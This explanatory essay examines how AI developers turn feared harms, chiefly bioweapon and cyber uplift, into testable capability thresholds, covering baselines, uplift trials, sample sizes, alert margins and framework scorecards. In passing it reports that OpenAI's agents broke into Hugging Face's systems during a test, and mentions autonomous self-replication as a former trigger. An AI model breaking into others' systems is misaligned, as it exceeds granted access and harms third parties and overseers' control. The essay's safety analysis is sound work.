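# Turning feared AI harms into capability criteria before the models exist

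## What is a capability criterion, and why write it before the model exists?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections the developer will put in place once a model has them. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published the first ones in late 2023. Most of these abilities did not yet exist in any model, so the companies had to describe them in words and leave the testing for later.

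Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". These words are looser than they look, because OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice and uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

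Suppose a study finds that biology graduates with the model complete a third more of the laboratory steps than graduates without it, but nobody in either group finishes the whole job. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. One could argue that such a large gain is "meaningful assistance", and the other that the model fails "enables them to create" because no one created anything. They could also disagree about whether a degree counts as "basic", whether ten years' experience as a laboratory technician does, and how to recreate the tools of 2021 for participants in 2026.

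A real threshold has been ambiguous in a similar way. In February 2026 Anthropic described a dangerous level of AI-driven research as one that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Five weeks later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It had meant the second. The two may differ widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now explains in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress.

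### From a threat model to a criterion

Developers can narrow such gaps by settling more before the test. They start with a threat model, a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI changes the outcome. "A biology graduate with no laboratory experience tries to make a known pathogen, and an AI model gets them past the stage where such attempts usually fail" is specific enough to count, while "AI could help terrorists" is too vague.

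The capability threshold is the sentence in the framework that states the level of ability the developer treats as dangerous, such as OpenAI's sentence about novices. A capability criterion makes that threshold testable by adding the task, the comparison, the required level and the rule for deciding. In an invented example, two hundred biology graduates attempt a stated laboratory procedure, half with the model and half with only a search engine. The threshold is crossed if the model group's completion rate is at least double the other group's and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The numbers are arbitrary, but two readers with the same results would have to agree on whether the threshold was crossed.

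The procedure in that example would have to be harmless, so it is a proxy task, meaning a safe, measurable stand-in for the dangerous one. The uplift is the gain from having the model, measured against a baseline, which here is the search engine.

Companies disagree on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), compares with whatever is currently available, including models that anyone can download. A 2026 model that matched its competitors could therefore show large uplift on OpenAI's baseline and none on Microsoft's. The Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers, sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline ignores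 changes in the world unrelated to AI, while a moving one can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single step looks alarming.

### If a model can do X, protection Y must be in place

A threshold matters because a company promises to act when a model reaches it. The promise is usually an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place. At OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the next level, Critical, it must also have them during development, and until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough, it is to "halt further development". A company can make such a promise about an ability no model has yet, and it doesn't have to build the protection until the ability is close.

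Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on such policies at about the same time. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its first version on 17 May 2024. That same month, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. By June 2025, more than a dozen developers had signed and then published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in most of the twelve companies' policies it compares. Governments have since become involved, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

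Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The revision kept more of the "if" half of the commitment, which names the capabilities that trigger action, than of the "then" half, which promises a response.

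OpenAI carried out one if-then commitment in full in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of hacking ability for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened its security controls and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

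OpenAI read the "if" strictly here, since doubt was enough to start the process weeks before it reached a firm finding. It was more lenient with the "then". Taken literally, "halt further development" might have meant stopping all work on Astra, but OpenAI continued the work that met the new controls. It could reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it was doing at the time.

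### What an early definition buys

Protections take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as a main reason for setting thresholds before development, since defences against weapons-related and cyber risks may need long preparation. In October 2024, Anthropic described the layers of filtering and monitoring its teams were building for a level none of its models had reached. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds lead time into testing with "alert thresholds", which are meant to go off when a model might reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment.

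The 2025 framework did not specify what Critical-level safeguards would be, so OpenAI had to work them out when Astra was already in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research, as well as monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. The omission doesn't account for all of this, since some of it followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

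A developer with a finished model can also be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, because it has already spent the money and its rivals are about to release their own models. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. This is expert opinion about incentives and doesn't show that any company has done it. Still, a criterion is harder to bend to fit a result if it was written before the result came in.

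Writing a criterion in advance constrains the developer only somewhat, because the developer can also rewrite the criterion. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. After the February 2026 rewrite, it reworded the threshold for AI research twice more, in April and in July. The rewordings may well be improvements, and Anthropic logs each one in public, so outsiders can at least see when the threshold changes.

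Outsiders need something to check, and the experts in the survey wanted thresholds that external actors could verify. Anthropic's first policy, for example, contained specific rules, so in October 2024 the company could report exactly where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are meant to draw out a model's best performance. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Nobody could have compiled that list from a promise to test "regularly" and "thoroughly". The new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, on the grounds that the science could not yet support a precise figure. That is probably true, but the changes also leave fewer ways for Anthropic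 to fall short.

### What it costs

People who write a capability criterion before the model exists have to describe a danger that nobody has observed, and sometimes they pick the wrong one. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company demoted it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. Anthropic explained that the original trigger had been an attempt to have "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not require those safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI similarly put autonomous replication on a list of topics for further research.

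To limit the guesswork, OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it can identify a plausible causal path to it, can measure the relevant ability, and expects severe harm that existing tools could not already produce and that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These conditions are sensible for a rule that somebody has to apply, but the measurement condition means that the choice of thresholds depends partly on what people know how to test.

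The threshold also tends to be written early and the rest of the criterion late. In 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, on the grounds that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot say in any detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The admission is honest, but leaving the tests open loses some of the benefit of defining the threshold early, because people who already have the model will choose them. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that confidently ruling out its AI-research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like", even for a model it judged to be below the threshold.

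### Why developers limit ability and not risk

A framework could set a risk threshold instead of criteria for abilities. A risk threshold is a ceiling on the probability and severity of the harm itself, such as "no more than one chance in a million per year that this model contributes to an attack killing thousands". Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail.

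AI developers have no such records, and many of the failures they worry about would come from people trying to cause them. A rough formula shows where the difficulty sits:

extra harm per year = attempts per year × added chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If a model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds an expected 0.2 successes a year when there are ten attempts and twenty when there are a thousand. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but the risk differs a hundredfold. An uplift study can help estimate the change in the chance of success, at least for a proxy task. Nobody has good figures for the number of attempts, which depends on attackers' intentions, policing, and how well the safeguards hold. Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement among their experts that reliable methods for estimating such risks are lacking.

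The Frontier Model Forum presents the capability threshold as a compromise between risk and compute thresholds. Capabilities are more closely related to harm than computing power is, and they are easier to measure than risk. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a capable model with less computing power. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

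The compromise still depends on a risk estimate, but one made at an earlier stage, where it is harder to see. To draw the line at help for novices, someone must already have judged that novices are numerous and willing enough for such help to matter. Google DeepMind sets its levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Deciding which paths count as "main" is a judgement about likelihood. The frameworks often state the severity half of a risk threshold openly, but the probability is missing. Anthropic, for example, ties its threshold for novel weapons to events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents.

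A capability threshold also doesn't account for circumstances, as the Forum concedes. The same ability poses a different risk in a model that only a few vetted laboratories can use than in one that anyone can download. Anthropic has partly filled that gap. Since 2026 its policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

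## What steps lead from a harm to a test, and what is lost at each?

A developer worried about an AI-assisted epidemic has to replace that harm with something it can measure, because it can't cause an epidemic to test its model. This usually takes six steps: the developer describes a threat model, finds the point where attackers now get stuck, identifies the ability that would get them past it, chooses a proxy task for that ability, scores the model on the task, and sets a rule that turns the score into a decision. Each step rests on an assumption. If each assumption had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all six would be right only about 53% of the time.

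*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes one harm through most of these steps. The harm is an epidemic that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, leaves anthrax and state weapons programmes to separate analyses. Every developer has to limit the harms it considers in this way. It assumes that its short list includes the harms that matter, and its tests won't catch any that it left out.

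### From the harm to the missing ability

The threat model describes how the harm could happen. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or start from something models do well and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum thinks good threat modelling usually does both. Either way, analysts assume that a real attacker would follow the path they describe, which is partly guesswork because there are so few past attacks to learn from.

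The next step is to find where people now fail on the route to the harm. Righetti identifies three obstacles for the lone attacker: knowing what to make, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the attack. A developer that tests for one of these assumes that experts have correctly identified what stops people. If a different obstacle is stopping them, a model can remove the tested one and add almost no danger. If attackers can get around the tested obstacle, a model can fail the test and still help them. Similarly, in AI research, a tireless AI engineer speeds up a laboratory that is short of engineers much more than one that is short of computing power.

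The next step is to identify an ability that would help someone overcome the obstacle. Where the obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, Righetti imagines an "AI Lab Coach" that teaches techniques and helps when experiments go wrong. At this step, the developer assumes that the model it is testing must have the ability by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) points out that developers typically test one model at a time, but an attacker could take ideas from one model and practical help from another, even though neither would be enough alone.

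### From the ability to a verdict

Testing the dangerous ability directly would often be illegal or unsafe, so developers use a proxy task and assume that performance on it carries over to the real one. That assumption may be wrong in either direction. A laboratory trial could overstate the danger because it gives participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It could also understate the danger because a determined group might keep trying for a year, longer than most volunteers would.

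Treating a score as a measure of the model's capability also assumes that the testers elicited the best the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how testers elicited the result is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites the safety lab Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail when testers simply ask the question, then succeed when testers give them tools and a better set-up. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can also look incapable of tasks it could do. Some developers therefore test a separate version that refuses much less, since attackers may find ways around the refusals.

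The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers elicit as much capability as the relevant attackers realistically could. This is sensible, but how much effort it takes depends on the threat model, because a novice typing into a chatbot and a funded team that retrains the model call for very different amounts. Outsiders also keep finding better elicitation techniques after a release, so the Forum suggests allowing for such improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google does to speed up AI research with its models, so it may count its own rate of progress as evidence.

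The last step is deciding which score corresponds to a real reduction in barriers, which the Forum describes as one of the hardest parts of the exercise. In biology, developers can use human expert performance as the threshold. If novices using the model score well below it, the developer concludes that the barrier remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people who are slightly worse than experts aren't dangerous. The threshold is also more useful for ruling danger out than for confirming it, because an attacker with expert-level help on one task may still fail at the next.

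The rule also has to cover weak evidence. Suppose a small trial has twenty people in each group, and two people finish the task without the model while five finish with it. The difference could easily be luck, but it is also compatible with a large effect. A rule that requires proof of danger would not count the model as over the threshold, but one that requires proof of safety would make the developer act as if it were. OpenAI applied the second kind of rule to Astra, based on a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments.

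### Three kinds of assessment

Developers don't run the whole chain for every model. The Frontier Model Forum sorts their tests into three kinds, which differ in cost and in how many of the assumptions they rely on.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. If the new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is too. If the two are about equal and the older one needed safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. The method can't show how dangerous a stronger model is, and it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Benchmarks also saturate. Once the best models all score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable. And a model with mediocre general scores might have an important new ability that the benchmarks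 don't cover, such as following laboratory work through images.

In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model has the specific ability that experts think attackers lack. This may take from a few days to a couple of weeks and involves question sets, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes trials with participants. If the model clearly fails, that is good evidence that the obstacle remains, provided the experts chose the right obstacle and the testers tried hard enough. If it passes, the obstacle may be gone, but an attack still might not work.

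A threat simulation tries out a large part of the scenario from beginning to end. Novices might attempt a safe version of the main laboratory steps, some with a model and some without, or the model might attack a realistic but isolated computer network on its own. Nobody has to guess which step is the obstacle, and the difference between the groups of novices measures uplift directly. A threat simulation is the most realistic of the three, but its tasks are still proxies, and a null result may only mean that the trial was too small.

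Simulations are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models, rather than repeating them for each release. This again requires a relative assessment, because a developer that relies on last year's trial has to show that this year's model is similar enough for the result to hold.

### What a threshold sentence leaves open

One of Anthropic's current thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anyone testing for this still has to decide who the actor is, what to compare the model with, which task to use, how large an effect counts, how hard to try to elicit the capability, how much statistical confidence to demand, and who makes the final decision.

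The verdict depends heavily on these choices, as some made-up results for the earlier trial with two hundred biology graduates show. Suppose 10 of the hundred with only a search engine finish the procedure, and 24 of the hundred with the model do. The completion rate has more than doubled and the gap is too large to put down to chance, so the verdict under the earlier rule is "crossed". Each row below changes one thing and turns the verdict into "not crossed".

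| Open choice | What changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Which actor? | Experienced technicians take part | 50 finish without the model and 60 with it |
| Which baseline? | The comparison group has a free, downloadable model | 20 finish without the new model and 24 with it |
| Which task? | Participants must complete a whole sequence of procedures | Nobody in either group finishes |
| How large an effect? | The rule requires tripling | 30 would have to finish, and 24 do |
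| How much elicitation? | Testers use the public version, which refuses many questions | 12 finish with the model |
| How much confidence? | Testers must be 95% confident that the true effect is at least a doubling | The data fit anything from about 1.2 to 4.8 times the original rate |
| Who decides? | Executives can overrule the testers | They judge the procedure too easy to count |

A developer with an awkward result could defend any of these alternatives, so it matters whether it chose before or after seeing the data. Some developers therefore preregister, writing down the questions, scoring and analysis before the test. The Frontier Model Forum sees the value of this but warns that testers often discover flaws in a new kind of evaluation only while running it, so a fixed plan can lock them into a bad test. Testers could still preregister and publish any departures from the plan, with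 reasons.

Frameworks settle some of the choices. For its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic describes the actor as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often leaving open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. That baseline is clear enough in principle, but it gets harder to recreate each year as people forget how to work without generative AI and search engines build it in.

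The size of the effect usually stays vague. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "amplify" could mean a 10% increase or a tenfold one.

The Forum notes that some developers separate the people who run the tests from the people who act on the results, so that testers don't face project pressures directly. Company leaders still normally make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like, and says the best long-term answer is for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

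### When is a tripled risk significant?

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't be enough to determine expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the severity. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. That gives 0.1 expected successful attacks a year, or one a decade. If a model raises the chance to 0.03%, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 100 to 300 a year.

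The model has tripled the risk, but 99.97% of attempts still fail. Whether that increase is significant depends on the developer's tolerance, the amount of extra harm it will accept, which has not been stated. Further testing of the model cannot show what the tolerance should be. The model's extra harm is four times a limit of 50 extra expected deaths a year, but well within a limit of 500.

A trial couldn't measure these probabilities directly either. Distinguishing 0.03% from 0.01% would take nearly 80,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Testers therefore use tasks on which people succeed far more often, and someone then has to judge what a gain on the easier task implies about the rare event. This can't be done mechanically because, for instance, a completion rate that starts at 40% cannot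 triple, while the probability of the rare event can.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a procedure for making that judgement. Experts use evidence such as benchmark scores to estimate how much AI would change each factor in the formula. A simulation then combines their estimates and carries the uncertainty through to the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios and finds that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven. The increase came from more attackers and more attempts, as well as higher odds of success and greater damage. If that is right, the invented example is too optimistic because it holds the number of attempts constant. But the paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet.

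Righetti's estimate shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose a randomised trial finds that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates complete a demanding virology task, and an expert panel rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without the AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%.

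Only some of the inputs are based on the trial result. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates who would attempt such an attack doubles, which no laboratory trial could show.

Righetti concludes that this increase would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI's definition describes the size of a disaster, while Righetti's figure is a yearly average that comes from a small chance of a very large one. Comparing them properly would require knowing what probability of such a disaster OpenAI is willing to accept, which its definition doesn't state.

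*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal that sorts severity into six levels and likelihood into nine bands, for cases where the data can't support more precise estimates. A developer would still have to say which combinations of severity and likelihood are unacceptable.

### How the frameworks score

Most developers haven't said what steps they take to get from a harm to a test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, all from the group SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial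 scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published the reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that others in the industry have already put in writing.

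In risk analysis, the area that includes tolerances and thresholds, the best answers combined scored 39%, the lowest of any area. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, though some gave a severity alone, such as xAI's figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. On numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve scored 10% or less, typically because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful.

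Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less precise between versions. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates".

The overall percentages deserve some scepticism. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that several of the same researchers helped write. It borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the study calls the criteria aspirational, so a young field is almost bound to score badly. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The grades measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a developer could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. The ranking isn't robust either. This study puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind,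 while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The finding that nobody states a probability is much more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the documents. It also seems to hold for newer versions than the ones the study graded. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires its safeguards to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" and lets the "appropriate governance function" decide when they have.

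The Frontier Model Forum argues that society as a whole, not developers alone, should determine how much risk is acceptable, which is a respectable reason for leaving the number out. But developers release models in the meantime, and every release implies that somebody found the remaining risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that chooses safeguards without stating a risk tolerance has still set one, but outsiders can't examine it.

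### How early should the alarm go off?

Protections take time to build, so Google DeepMind (2024) proposed running "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. The alert thresholds in its current framework serve the same purpose. They are set below the dangerous level to leave a safety margin, which Google DeepMind calls a buffer.

The margin has to cover everything that could happen before the next assessment:

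margin = (expected rise per month × months until the next assessment) + expected gains from better elicitation + allowance for measurement error

Suppose experts set the danger line at 80 points on a hypothetical test. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the next assessment is six months away, better elicitation might add 5 points, and measurement error could hide another 4. The margin is 18 + 5 + 4 = 27 points, so the alarm should go off at 53. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the margin should grow to 45 points and the alarm should go off at 35. A developer still using the old threshold of 53 would approve a model that scores 50, and a successor could cross the danger line five months later, before the next assessment.

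Testers can estimate measurement error by repeating the test. Apart from the testing schedule, everything else in the sum is a prediction about future models or future users, so the safety margin depends on how accurate those predictions are. The formula also assumes that scores rise steadily, but a new training method can make them jump. The Frontier Model Forum warns that near a threshold, even a small benchmark gain could correspond to meaningful progress towards it. Some developers monitor models during training for departures from the usual pattern, but the Forum says they can't yet reliably predict what a benchmark gain will mean for real-world ability.

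More frequent testing makes the forecast less important. With monthly assessments and the original rate of progress, the margin in the example shrinks from 27 points to 12. Developers can run automated benchmarks that often, but not a large trial with human participants. Longer gaps between assessments call for wider margins. Anthropic's 2024 revision lengthened the gap and dropped the fixed margin.

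Wide margins cause false alarms, which take up the time of testers and experts. Google DeepMind may adjust an alert threshold if the pace of progress makes the buffer too small. If a model triggers the alert but the company judges that it is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable, its response may also include updating the threshold. That update is right if the earlier forecast was too pessimistic, but a developer in a hurry to release would want to make it too. Because the framework gives no figures for its alert thresholds, a reader can't tell from it whether an update was made to correct a forecast or to hasten a release.

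## What does "meaningful uplift to a novice" mean when it is measured?

The novice threshold in biology is the closest AI developers have to a shared criterion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), its members' policies typically contained slight variations on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. An uplift trial can test this directly, but the result depends on whom the researchers recruit and what the comparison group is allowed to use, and the companies' descriptions of both differ.

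### The wording at three companies

Anthropic gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example of a basic technical background. OpenAI requires that background to be *relevant*, so a civil engineer probably counts as a novice for Anthropic but may not for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's May 2025 wording was "low-resourced actor", which is more about resources than training and could cover an experienced virologist working alone with little money.

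None of the three gave a number for how much help would count. Google DeepMind, for instance, required a "substantial increase" in the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such wording may make results hard to compare between companies.

Anthropic used to be more specific about the baseline. In May 2025 it compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker who had funding and up to a year but started with no specialist expertise. The novice threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no baseline year. The year 2023 now appears only in a footnote to the separate threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026. The novice threshold has also narrowed from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to only chemical and biological ones with "serious potential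 for catastrophic damages".

Uplift can be measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's 2025 framework, or against one that moves with rival models, and the gap between the two baselines grows every year. Suppose 5% of novices complete some task with the tools of 2021, 12% with the best rival model of 2026 and 15% with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by only a quarter compared with the rival. With the fixed baseline, a developer might have to restrict a model even though attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere. The moving baseline instead allows risk creep, where small increases that each seem acceptable add up to a large one.

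Anthropic now uses both kinds of comparison, at different points. Its Risk Reports must assess the absolute level of risk, but the company may also argue that its models add little to the risk that rival models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. This seems better than defining the threshold relative to rival models, because readers can see how much of the case for a release depends on what competitors have already done.

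### Ratio or difference?

Researchers can express uplift in two ways:

uplift as a ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

uplift as a difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If a model raises novices' success on a hard task from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If it raises their success on an easier task from 40% to 70%, the ratio is 1.75 and the difference is 30 points. The hard task therefore shows the larger uplift when measured by ratio, but the smaller one when measured by difference.

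Expected harm depends on how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success, which is the difference between the success rates with and without it. But a difference measured on an easy proxy task is hard to apply to a real attack that almost always fails. A 30-point gain on the proxy, for example, doesn't imply a 30-point gain on the attack. A ratio is easier to apply, though this still assumes that a model that doubles success on one task roughly doubles it on another.

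*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but in a small trial, seeing no successes may be luck. If 5% of people would succeed unaided, a comparison group of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no successes.

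The maximum possible ratio also depends on the comparison group's score. If people without the model score 25%, perfect scores with the model are a fourfold uplift, so the trial could never show the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of what a study should be able to detect. A criterion that specifies only "fivefold" is therefore incomplete, because it might be impossible to meet on one task and easy on another.

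### How many people a trial needs

Whichever measure researchers choose, the trial has to be large enough to tell an effect from luck. By the usual statistical standards, which include an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

where a is the success rate without the model, b is the rate with it and m is the average of the two. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the part in square brackets comes to about 1.18. Its square is 1.40, and dividing by 0.01 gives 140 people per group. A trial with 75 per group would have only about an even chance of detecting this tripling.

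| Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | about 770 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 points | 140 |
| 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 points | 23 |
| 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 points | 42 |
| 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 3 points | about 2,000 |

The first three rows all show a tripling, but detecting it on the hardest task takes more than thirty times as many participants as on the easiest. The last row is the earlier comparison with a rival model. If the baseline changes as rival models do, the effect becomes so small that a trial with human participants could hardly ever detect it.

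Vaccaro and colleagues think the usual statistical standards are wrong for this purpose. Most behavioural researchers try mainly to avoid false alarms, but here missing a real danger is worse, so they ask for at least 95% power. Detecting the rise from 5% to 15% then requires about 230 people per group instead of 140.

### Trials on paper

Most of the early trials asked people to write plans. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on biological threat questions, some with the model and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND, a policy research organisation, reported a similar exercise the same year. Attack plans scored slightly higher with one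 of its two models and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was significant. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI's used a research version with fewer restrictions. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

Anthropic ran a planning trial in 2025 that informed a decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. As of July 2025, the institute listed no human uplift trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in 2024.

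According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the internet group scored 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Both models were below Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections, which was 2.8 times. Every participant, including those using Opus 4, made critical errors.

Still, Opus 4 was only narrowly below the threshold. With the internet group at 25%, the threshold is a score of 70%, and Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. That makes the uplift range about 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes the threshold. This range treats the internet group's score as exact, which it can't be with so few people. If that group had scored 22%, the same Opus 4 plans would have counted as an uplift of nearly 2.9 times and crossed the threshold. The Sonnet 4 result is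 much clearer, since even the top of its range is only about 2.1 times.

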